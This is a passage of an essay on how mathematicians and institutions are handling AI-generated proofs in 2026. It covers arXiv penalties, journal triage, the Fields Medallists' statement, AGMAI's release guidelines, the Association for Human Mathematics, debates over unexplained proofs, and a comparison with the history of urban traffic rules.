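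The mathematician Timothy Chow objected that this was a double standard. If people have properly vetted an argument, he wrote, its origin shouldn't matter. He also doubted that anyone could clearly separate human proofs from AI proofs. Chow once sat on a prize committee that considered a proof relying on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code outsiders cannot read. When he tried to run the notebook, he had to email one of the authors for a crucial missing component. The committee awarded the prize anyway. A strict rule for machine-made proofs would have to specify how to treat such hybrids.

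Riehl replied that she had set the higher standard deliberately. Human proofs come with more evidence than appears on the page, because authors can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. An AI-generated text has no author who has worked through the problem and can answer questions. Chow came to partly accept the double standard, for a tactical reason. Most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants but loathed AI-written proofs, so he thought this dislike might persuade them to accept software that could check such proofs.

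Chow's practical objection is more serious. An author who admitted using AI might face months of work with a proof assistant that they could avoid by lying, and Chow thought it obvious that most people would lie. Another participant, Jason Rute, had met a doctoral student who got a key thesis idea from an AI model and was afraid to admit it. Formalization has become much faster since that exchange, so lying now saves less work, but it still saves some.

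Riehl and Tao both saw merit in a compromise in which authors would formalize only the most intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual way, by citing earlier papers. Riehl thought that as mathematical writing becomes easier to produce, authors should take back some of the work they now leave to readers. The compromise could apply to everyone, which would remove both the double standard and the reward for lying.

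Even full verification would leave much of a referee's job undone. On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a tweet that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can describe it consistently using complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. He attached a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch for Quanta Magazine, Kakaes quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then formally proved a version of the statement. Abouzaid said this was making people confident that the result was true, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's proof and connecting it to the formal one had only begun. Riehl's rule would have protected readers from a false theorem, but they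 would still have lacked a paper they could learn from.

### What arXiv and the journals enforce

Most mathematicians post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal reviews them, and arXiv penalizes authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, described the penalties in a May 2026 note reproduced by FlowingData (2026). Authors receive a one-year ban if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI model wrote. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and stray comments from the model, such as a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before arXiv will take it. New contributors also need an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan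 Management Review Middle East.

This is close to a traffic rule, with a defined offence and a fixed penalty. A moderator can apply it without judging the mathematics. Dietterich argues that if authors leave such traces in a paper, nobody can trust anything else in it. But the rule catches only careless authors. Someone who deletes the stray comments and checks that the references exist can still submit a proof they don't understand. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale. The ban also gives journals more work, since they must review a banned author's later papers before those papers can go on arXiv.

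Journals have not settled on a common approach. The Leiden drafters note that many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, and they expect the form of disclosure to keep changing. They tell referees to follow their publisher's rules on using AI. Because these rules can differ, they want professional societies to take the lead. Progress on publishing has been slow. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for a summit, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists publication among the topics that future summits may cover.

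### Automated triage and AI refereeing

Journals could also use AI to enforce their rules. Tao would allow them to triage submissions with software that flags weak ones before an editor spends time on them. He compares this to the plagiarism detection that journals already use, but acknowledges that AI triage would be controversial.

Triage works well against a flood of bad papers, but it can do little about the abundance of proofs that Tao expects, because it saves less work when more submissions deserve a full review. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 deserve a full review, and a filter removes 80 percent of the weak papers and wrongly removes 5 percent of the good ones. Referees then receive 180 weak papers and 95 good ones, which reduces their workload by almost three quarters. Now suppose AI tools improve until 800 of the 1,000 submissions deserve a full review.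 The same filter passes 40 weak papers and 760 good ones, so it reduces the workload by only a fifth, and it wrongly rejects 40 good papers instead of 5.

Authors would also adapt. Anyone with access to a similar filter could have an AI model revise a draft until it passed. Passing the filter would then become a target and, as Goodhart's law predicts, a less reliable sign of quality. Some checks are harder to game. A proof assistant, for example, will reject an invalid step however polished the writing is.

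AI refereeing goes further than triage, because a model would assess the paper itself. It might find a gap in a long argument that a tired volunteer would miss. The Leiden drafters permit this where the publisher allows it, as long as referees explain how they used AI and take responsibility for any significant recommendation, which would keep a person in charge of the verdict.

Tao wants to keep human referees more to help mathematicians accept results than to catch errors. A referee is often among the first people outside the author's circle to study a result closely. If journals used models to write every report, they could publish an AI-generated paper that no human had read carefully. Even if the reports were correct, mathematicians would be no closer to accepting the result.

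### The Fields Medallists' statement

These rules apply only to people who want something from a journal or from arXiv. An AI company can announce a theorem on its own website, and a journal cannot reject a paper that nobody has submitted to it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Kakaes, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found a singularity, a point at which a solution breaks down. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper lists OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. That fits badly with the Leiden principle that specific people take credit and responsibility.

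On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal responded to the wider race among AI companies with *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao signed and posted on his blog. They argue that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve them to gain understanding. Companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground". Tao's signature drew attention because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier.

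The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, chose not to sign. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This is a problem for rules that require an author to understand a whole proof, since mathematicians have already accepted a major theorem that only a group can vouch for.

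The statement contributes little to rule-making. The medallists propose no specific rules, and they write that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology. Tao regretted that there had been no time for a consultation like the one in Leiden.

### The Advisory Group and OpenAI's release

The statement did have one traceable effect. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer writes that OpenAI's response to it first prompted the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer, who had signed the statement, is one of the group's nine members, as is Gowers. OpenAI had approached some of the members about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead and announced it on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*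 (AGMAI, 2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Members are unpaid for this work and acknowledge that they have no decision-making power at any company.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, reported that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. It surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September.

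The members begin by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. The rest of the document is for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks on it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
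- deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalized;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

The last item would correct a bias in the public evidence, because companies tend to announce successes and leave out failures. AGMAI also wants companies to help fund the work of understanding their results. Existing non-profit institutions would distribute the money so that companies could not direct the research.

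OpenAI released its papers a week later, on 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which opposes the companies' involvement in the field, accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise. The accusation is only partly fair, because AGMAI asked companies to stop such testing but also wanted them to release any significant results responsibly and as soon as possible, and OpenAI already had results. The quality of the papers is a better test. Calegari judged them atrociously written and poorly attributed, so they fell short of the first item on the list. AGMAI had foreseen that models might not manage good exposition and asked companies to do the best they could, so bad writing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI made no effort. Still, AGMAI could not hold back the papers until they were better.

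### Control over recognition

The Leiden drafters concede that mathematicians lack the influence over corporate decisions that they have in universities and public policy. Supporters of common rules can reply that the institutions still control recognition. A company can publish a theorem, but it cannot appoint someone to a university post or award a public research grant or a society's prize. Funders can also attach conditions, and the drafters want them to consider the Declaration's values when assessing projects that involve industry.

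Employers can also change what they reward. Participants in the Harvard summit concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing rapidly and that academic incentives must change with them. They want mathematicians to get credit for large collaborations and for helping the profession adapt. Departments can use some of their recommendations on hiring and review now, though the participants accept that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on staff.

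Recognition gives institutions real power over a doctoral student or professor who is deciding whether to submit an unread AI proof. Institutions have less power over companies, though companies do seek academic approval. Google DeepMind had already received publicity for its AlphaProof system in 2024, when it announced that the system had solved three difficult competition problems. Scientific American reports that the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later.

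Companies also depend on outsiders to confirm and explain their results. After Alpöge's tweet, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago did enough of the computations to convince himself that the theorem was true, and wrote a note that streamlined the argument. Mathematicians could refuse to do this for companies that ignore the rules, but a refusal would be hard to maintain. The results interest the people best able to explain them, and anyone who helped anyway could be the first to publish a clear account.

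The way mathematicians earn recognition may also encourage the wrong work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that under the economics of the field, results were mistaken for the real work of mathematics long before current AI. Tao likewise wants mathematicians to put less weight on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition and refereeing. A department that hires mainly on the strength of new theorems rewards results, which are also what companies announce. The department's young mathematicians would have little reason to spend a year explaining a proof that a machine had found.

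## The case for barring AI, and the case for not waiting for human understanding

Tao and the Leiden drafters expect mathematicians to use AI, and they want people to understand what it produces. Both parts of that compromise have opponents. Some mathematicians want their colleagues to stop using AI in research altogether, which in Tao's comparison would mean closing the streets to cars. Other people see no reason to hold back a machine-checked theorem until someone can explain it, because they think it is useful even if nobody understands the proof.

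### Mathematics as a practice

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich of Baruch College in New York argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. The paper, first drafted in late July, begins with an experiment from earlier that month. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the project to Danus, an AI system that had no access to the finished work. According to Cheng and two co-authors, Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof. Earlier AI systems had mastered textbook problems and found counterexamples, but mathematicians still had to write up and explain new ideas, whereas Danus could produce the whole paper.

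Weinreich's main premise, which he takes from Thurston, is that doing mathematics is an end in itself. He thinks mathematicians are like athletes, whose job is less to win than to play well. He points out that seminar organizers invite people to speak about whatever they last proved, however minor, and that doctoral students can work on almost anything as long as the papers are good. He adds that mathematicians value hard problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly for the research they inspire, and that a problem's importance often deters people from competing over it.

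If the point of mathematics is for people to practice it, a paper serves as evidence that its author has worked at the deepest level of the subject and completely understood one piece of it. An AI-written paper doesn't provide that evidence, so employers and colleagues lose their main way of judging mathematicians.

Weinreich also argues that people develop understanding by writing. He expects readers to understand work they have written up themselves better than papers they have refereed or their own napkin sketches, because writing out an argument builds the mental structures that later ideas depend on. He therefore rejects Tao's suggestion that mathematicians could earn prestige by verifying and digesting machine-made proofs. Checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring to him, and he expects companies to offer to automate that work too. When Tao explained an AI-found counterexample to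 the Jacobian conjecture on his blog, he disclosed that the explanation was a report of AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but has only passed on the grandmasters' moves.

The evidence that mathematicians value practice above results is mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford observes that solving a famous 100-year-old problem has been the pinnacle of a career and has almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. The argument about writing is more convincing, but it supports a narrower rule than a ban. Someone who gets a proof from an AI model, works through it and writes it up alone has still done the writing. Weinreich's case for excluding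 that person depends on his further claim that people make deeper progress when they discover solutions themselves.

Part of his case would hold even if AI improved every mathematician's understanding. He argues that AI companies use mathematics to advertise a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and that the public will judge mathematicians by whose money they took. He objects, for instance, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, the contest that assessed their own models. Its directors were unpaid, but corporate donations went towards research grants for the referees. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, also opposes using these models because of their environmental cost and the conduct of the companies that make them.

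### Co-ownership and other proposals

Weinreich wants every mathematics department to set up an AI committee immediately, without waiting for a national plan. Departments could restrict AI in student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. They could also spend more on talks, seminars and conference travel. National and international institutions would direct grants, awards and conferences towards what he calls "natural mathematics", the human alternative to AI-generated work. Individuals could call themselves "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan", once those terms are defined, to let collaborators know what to expect.

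His most original proposal is that, once AI use has become mainstream, journals should replace authorship with co-ownership of mathematical ideas. Anyone who showed the understanding now expected of an author could claim co-ownership of a work, even after publication. Suppose three people publish a proof, and five years later another mathematician explains every step to a sceptical panel. That mathematician would become the fourth co-owner. The number of co-owners might range from a few to hundreds, depending on the paper. Journals would set the standard for demonstrating understanding and keep the records of co-ownership.

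Co-ownership resembles Tao's expert-talk rule but stays open to everyone after publication. It would therefore reward people who study an important proof later, and journals could apply it to a proof that no human found. Weinreich opposes AI but has designed a system that would work surprisingly well if AI produced many proofs.

He acknowledges that this would take time, and estimates that explaining an entire paper in full detail to an appropriately sceptical audience often takes a whole graduate course. At that rate, finding one co-owner for each of the roughly 700 papers OpenAI released in October would take about 700 courses, each with an audience able to judge the speaker. Weinreich replies that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have more time, and that he thinks it sounds like fun.

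### The Association for Human Mathematics

The essay ended with a call for like-minded colleagues to find each other. About 150 mathematicians emailed Weinreich over the next six weeks. This led to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which a group of more than 100 launched on 9 September 2026. Its stated main goal is to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). It set up working groups on subjects including teaching, hiring and journal policy.

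Membership of the Association for Human Mathematics is free and public, and the association's *Members* page lists two commitments. Members agree not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models, including papers, referee reports and lecture notes. They can also join the "AI-free caucus", whose members promise not to prompt AI tools when they look for proofs, explore examples or pose research questions.

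The AHM's binding rules are therefore milder than Weinreich's position. A member may ask an AI model for a proof and publish it, provided that the member writes the paper. The rules closely fit the argument that writing forms understanding, and let members decide for themselves on the argument about discovery. Most members go further than the rules require. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that 654 of the association's 1,008 members (65 percent) had joined the AI-free caucus as of 21 October. The association had grown from about 700 members in late September, but it still had far fewer members than the Fields medallists' statement had signatories, who did not have to commit to giving anything up.

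### If only some mathematicians abstain

The Association for Human Mathematics believes that both individual action and large-scale coordination are necessary. The amount of coordination needed depends on what abstaining is meant to protect. A mathematician who works without AI keeps the benefits of practice whatever colleagues do, just as a person can enjoy walking in a city full of cars. But a mathematician who abstains alone cannot reduce the number of submissions to a journal, persuade a government to fund human research or stop others from using AI to solve an open problem.

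Abstainers also have to compete for jobs. Weinreich grants that the incentives to use AI look strong now, but argues that a self-governing profession can change them. To see how large the change would have to be, suppose a mathematician with AI writes $k$ papers in the time an abstainer writes one, and a hiring committee counts each AI-free paper as $w$ ordinary papers. Someone who uses AI openly then scores $k$ and an abstainer scores $w$, so abstainers keep up only if $w$ is at least $k$.

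Someone who uses AI secretly would score $wk$. If the committee catches a share $p$ of these papers and discards them, the expected score falls to $wk(1-p)$. Lying then stops paying better than abstaining only when

$$k(1-p) \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If AI makes people five times as productive, the committee has to count each AI-free paper as five papers and catch at least 80 percent of those falsely claimed to be AI-free. If AI makes people 20 times as productive, the committee has to catch 95 percent. These thresholds would be lower if the penalty were harsher, such as dismissal, or if the committee judged candidates by their best paper and ignored how many they had written. Reserving posts for people who don't use AI would spare them from competing with those who use it openly, but they would still compete with those who use it secretly.

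Another difficulty, raised in Windows on Theory, is whether AI-free papers could cite results that used AI. Allowing such citations would make human mathematicians come to depend on the work they had rejected, while forbidding them would soon leave little to cite. Suppose an author cites 20 recent papers chosen at random. If 5 percent of recent papers used AI, the chance that none of the 20 did is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. If 20 percent used AI, the chance is about 1 percent. Real authors don't cite at random, and a field whose members all avoided AI could stay separate for longer, but it would have to give up useful theorems from outside.

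An agreement among academics would not bind AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) tries to influence them by withholding labour, and on 7 October it urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (*Statements*, 2026). A boycott could deprive companies of advice, expert referees and respectability. It would be much less likely to stop them from producing theorems, because they already employ mathematicians and some results no longer require a mathematician.

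Dan Abramov, a software developer and self-described "math noob", spent a month of free time in the summer of 2026 getting AI models to settle an open problem. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, describes asking Claude to choose a problem about surreal numbers, a system devised by John Conway that includes infinitely large numbers. The conjecture it settled on was 50 years old and concerns the system's version of whole numbers. If $ab = cd$, it says, then there are numbers $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ with

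$$a = ef, \quad b = gh, \quad c = eg, \quad d = fh.$$

Ordinary whole numbers behave this way. For example, $4 \times 9 = 6 \times 6$, and taking $e = f = 2$ and $g = h = 3$ gives all four factors. Abramov obtained a Lean proof that passed an online registry's mechanical checks, and a few people who knew both Lean and the field thought the formal statement looked correct. He had found the idea of solving a problem without understanding it "rather absurd", which added to its appeal.

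Weinreich himself writes that departments can ensure that human mathematicians at least persist as a minority, and this is the realistic aim for a partial boycott. Reserved posts, prizes and seminars could support such a minority without everyone's agreement, but they could not keep mathematics as a whole free of AI.

### Results that people can use

If Abramov's proof is correct, Conway's conjecture is true whether or not anyone understands why. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, said most plainly that this is enough, in a discussion of Tao's expert-talk rule. One wrote that "a proof is a proof" if someone has formally verified it. Another said that most people only consume mathematical results, so it is enough for them to know that some person or machine has proved Pythagoras's theorem.

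Mathematicians writing under their own names have defended parts of this view. Juhász asks what could justify ruling out a route to a discovery that would benefit the public. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but refuse because they value the understanding they gain from running experiments. He argues that either the problems mathematicians study have no value to the wider public, or keeping AI away from them harms the public. He believes the problems do have value, and notes that researchers have applied dynamics, differential equations and topological data analysis to detecting and treating cancer. He compares opponents of AI to a coachman who feels threatened by the first cars and insists that the real goal of travel is to enjoy the journey.

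Weinreich could answer that there is a third possibility, that a problem may be valuable mainly for the skills and ideas people develop while working on it, just as an athlete may run to train rather than to get somewhere. But this makes it harder to explain why the public should pay, a worry Weinreich shares. The comparison with cancer also works better for some theorems than others. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing any chemistry, but a theorem in pure mathematics usually helps nobody until someone sees how to apply it.

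Juhász does not go as far as the anonymous commenters. He is thinking of proofs that people can read, check and generalize, and he wants to preserve the human ability to understand mathematics. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a paper's Lemma 3.2 but not its main result, Theorem A. He still asks two or three other models to find mistakes in promising arguments, then reads the arguments critically himself. Both he and Juhász reject a ban, and neither argues that people can do without understanding.

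The case for unexplained proofs is strongest where people can use a result immediately. A commenter on Hacker News gave the example of a proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the proof came with a fast method for solving these problems, programmers could use it without knowing why it worked. Another commenter imagined a world in which an AI invents multivariable calculus, people cannot follow it, and a second AI uses it to build a model of electromagnetism. Physicists could still test the model's predictions in the laboratory.

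*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) already provides a less dramatic example. It reports a large test in which AI agents searched for Lean proofs of open problems. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. By then researchers were also using the agent in optimization, graph theory, algebraic geometry and quantum optics. A researcher who needs one inequality to finish an argument may not care how an agent proved it. But that researcher still understands the larger argument, so the example shows only that people can do without understanding some of the pieces.

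### Theorems that rest on unread or unproved ones

Mathematicians have long built on statements they could not explain. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) goes back to David Hilbert to show that the formal definition of proof allows this. Under that definition, a proof is a list of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ in which each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$ ("if $A_j$, then $A_i$"). The definition doesn't require a reader to understand the proof. If a person has proved $H \Rightarrow B$ and a machine then proves $H$, the two results together prove $B$, even if nobody knows why $H$ is true.

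For decades the most famous $H$ was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians proved many theorems that assumed it or a stronger version of it. By 2010, a group based in France had proved the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry, on the assumption that a generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that even an opaque proof of the original hypothesis would establish every theorem that depended on it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, long before anyone could have read it all.

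This is good evidence that an unread proof can be useful. But people had spent more than a century and a half learning what the Riemann hypothesis would imply, so they knew what to do with a proof. Nobody would have done that work for a machine-made theorem that nobody had asked for. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, notes that a computer could apply the rules of deduction to the standard axioms forever, without regard to meaning, and produce endless correct theorems, almost all of them worthless. Correctness therefore can't be the only source of value, and someone or something has to choose among the theorems.

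One defender of unexplained proofs on Hacker News accepts this and compares the future mathematician to the director of a huge research institute. The director doesn't read every paper, but decides which directions to pursue and judges whether the results together achieve anything. The commenter concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this when the researchers are superhuman machines.

The older precedents are weaker than they first appear. Another commenter cited Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, which shows how to smooth out the sharp points of certain geometric shapes. The mathematician Shreeram Abhyankar reportedly claimed that nobody truly understood the proof, yet everyone accepted it. A reply noted that lecturers can now teach a proof of the main case in an introductory course. Mathematicians used the theorem before they fully understood its proof, but they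 did eventually understand it.

The four colour theorem has stayed harder to absorb. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976, anyone could rerun the program, but nobody could realistically read all the cases. Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026) uses the controversy to separate two functions of a proof, certifying that a conclusion follows and explaining why. Specialists can still explain how the proof reduces all maps to a finite list of cases and why the list is complete, but an AI-written proof may have no overall plan that anyone has identified.

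Enayat also discusses PYTHIAGORA, an imaginary machine from a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav. It can settle any properly stated mathematical problem. Rav argues that proofs carry methods, constructions and links to other problems, all of which mathematicians would miss if they learned only whether each statement was true. A Lean proof gives them more than PYTHIAGORA would, because they can analyze it later. This makes it easier to justify publishing an unexplained proof now, provided that somebody eventually explains it.

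The incentive gap Tao describes could prevent this. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls finding what he considers his best theorem on the morning of a conference talk and announcing it in a remark on the last slide. He hoped a young mathematician would write it up, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. Bessis understood his own theorem, so the problem could be worse for a result that nobody understands.

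### Chess engines

Chess engines are a familiar example of machines that people trust without being able to explain their conclusions. Grandmasters can often see that an engine's move is good but not why, and they play it anyway. Nesterov notes that nobody can find the insight that lets a neural-network chess program beat a human by looking at its matrices, yet anyone can run it. He observes that people think of a program as something that runs rather than as an idea that someone understands.

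Lean checks every step of a formal proof, whereas in most positions a chess engine gives only a very good estimate, so the proof deserves more trust in that respect. The comparison with chess is less helpful on the purpose of the results. A Hacker News commenter objected that a memorized line is valuable in chess because it helps a player beat an opponent, while mathematics is cooperative and its point is comprehension. The objection holds for theorems that nobody applies, but it is weaker for an optimization method that saves fuel or a counterexample that stops people from trying to prove something false.

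Like Klowden and Tao, Windows on Theory points to the survival of chess, and concludes that completely rejecting AI would be unwise even in recreational mathematics. But chess survived partly because tournaments forbid players to consult the engines they train with. This rule is closer to a pedestrian zone than to a city closed to cars or an open road. Officials can enforce it by watching players in one hall for a few hours, but they could not watch a mathematician for the year or more that a research project may take.

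### Tsimerman's forecast

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, said in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that he thought AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he feared a conventional project might prepare them for a career that would no longer exist. He had also moved much of his research towards AI safety, where he hopes mathematicians can prove that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. According to Weinreich, he announced he would take academic leave to do this work at OpenAI.

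AI results since July make Tsimerman's two-year forecast look less extreme. When he made it, the best-known AI result was OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in the plane. By the end of November, AI had helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. These results do not show that AI is better than humans at every part of mathematics, which includes choosing questions and building theories.

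Tsimerman's reason for worrying differs from Tao's and Weinreich's. He has always enjoyed mathematics as a contest to solve hard problems first. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he told Quanta Magazine. If machines always win, he is not sure the work will be meaningful enough to keep him or others doing it. A system of credit for explaining proofs would preserve jobs for people who like explaining, but it would not restore the competition Tsimerman enjoys.

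Weinreich takes these decisions as evidence that AI destroys mathematical practice instead of assisting it, but they are better evidence of what one leading mathematician expects. If enough professors made the same choice, though, fewer students would learn to do mathematics without a machine, which could help make that expectation come true.

### What mathematics is for, and whether AI's spread is a choice

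Litt writes that mathematicians don't agree on their goals. Some want to solve problems, some treat mathematics as play or poetry, and some want above all to pass on their understanding. Now that machines can prove theorems, someone who values the activity itself has reason to bar a machine that replaces it, while someone who mainly wants true statements to use has little reason to wait for an explanation.

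Tao values several goals, so he wants some areas open to machines and others reserved for people. He and Weinreich both follow Thurston in valuing understanding above theorems, but they disagree about how people gain it. Tao thinks they can learn from a proof that a machine found, as he once learned from Bourgain's papers. Weinreich thinks they lose too much if they neither find nor write the proof. Teachers could test this by checking whether students who write up AI-found proofs handle a new problem as well as students who find proofs themselves.

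Evidence of that kind would not persuade someone who mainly wants results. That person would care about whether machines can keep choosing and applying useful theorems without human understanding. If machines cannot, even people who don't value explanation for its own sake will need it.

The other disagreement is about how much choice mathematicians have. Weinreich calls Tao and Tsimerman determinists, meaning that they take it as an axiom that mathematicians will need AI to stay current. The label only partly fits Tao. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him saying, "We don’t have to passively accept changes by external forces," and urging colleagues to organize and become activists. Tao believes mathematicians can choose where and how they use AI, while Weinreich believes they can also choose whether to use it.

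Weinreich accepts that the technology is here. For him, the choice is what mathematicians do with it, what their departments reward and whom they work for. Litt argues that any plan must work even if AI capabilities don't disappear, because the basic issue is the technology itself and not the behaviour of particular companies. He is replying to a more hopeful view, that companies will lose interest in mathematics or that a financial bubble will burst and return things to normal. Weinreich's reserved posts and co-ownership could meet Litt's condition, since neither requires AI to go away. A ban across the whole of mathematics would need the cooperation of companies, of academics who like the tools, and of amateurs like Abramov who never joined the profession.

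## How far the history of cars in cities supports the comparison

Tao and Weinreich disagree about how much choice mathematicians have over AI, and people in cities once faced a similar question about cars. Tao writes that people realized "only belatedly" that they needed planning and traffic rules because of the damage cars did. Research on cities supports much of what he writes about the damage, but it also shows that the rules came earlier than he suggests and casts doubt on how much relief separate roads bring.

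### Who wrote the traffic rules

American cities had traffic rules decades before they had most of their freeways. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an article adapted from his book *Fighting Traffic*, the University of Virginia historian Norton describes how fiercely people fought over those rules. Before 1920, Americans crossed streets wherever they liked, walked in them and let their children play there. The law was mostly on their side. In 1913 New York's Court of Appeals reasoned that cars were so large and heavy that motorists bore most of the responsibility for safety. In 1921 a judge struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that required pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

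According to Live Science's *Fighting Traffic*, Norton estimates that more than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents from 1920 to 1929. Most were pedestrians, and about half were children. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that bad publicity would lead to severe restrictions on driving, and his solution was to persuade people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". Motoring interest groups, which began to call themselves "motordom", campaigned to change laws, social norms and engineering standards.

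One of their tools was the word "jaywalker". It had meant someone who got in the way of other people on foot, but by the mid-1920s it meant someone who got in the way of cars. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that the word strengthened cars' claim to the street by casting doubt on whether pedestrians belonged there. In 1912, Kansas City became the first US city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*. In 1923, the Automobile Club of Southern California got the Los Angeles police to issue an order against jaywalking. The club supplied the signs and put up 60 along Broadway, as ITS International's *Walk, don't walk* recounts. In 1925, Los Angeles adopted an ordinance that gave vehicles precedence. A national safety conference based a model ordinance on it in 1927–28, and state and local jaywalking laws across the country descend from that model.

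Norton concludes that motordom had redefined the city street by 1930, and that this was neither a natural result of technical progress nor the choice of a democratic majority. Good rules may let walkers and drivers coexist, as Tao writes, but the early American rules favoured drivers. Those rules may still have saved lives, and so many people were dying that cities had good reason to separate people from cars. But many judges of the time thought drivers should be the ones restricted.

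This history supports Tao's wish for mathematicians to define good practice before AI vendors do. It also suggests asking who has to adapt under a proposed rule, although neither Tao nor Norton draws this parallel. Tao's expert-talk rule resembles the New York court's principle, because it makes the person who brings a machine-made proof responsible for understanding it. A journal that accepted unread proofs and left referees to find the errors would be closer to the jaywalking laws, because it would make the people already there adapt to the newcomers.

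### What highways did to city centres

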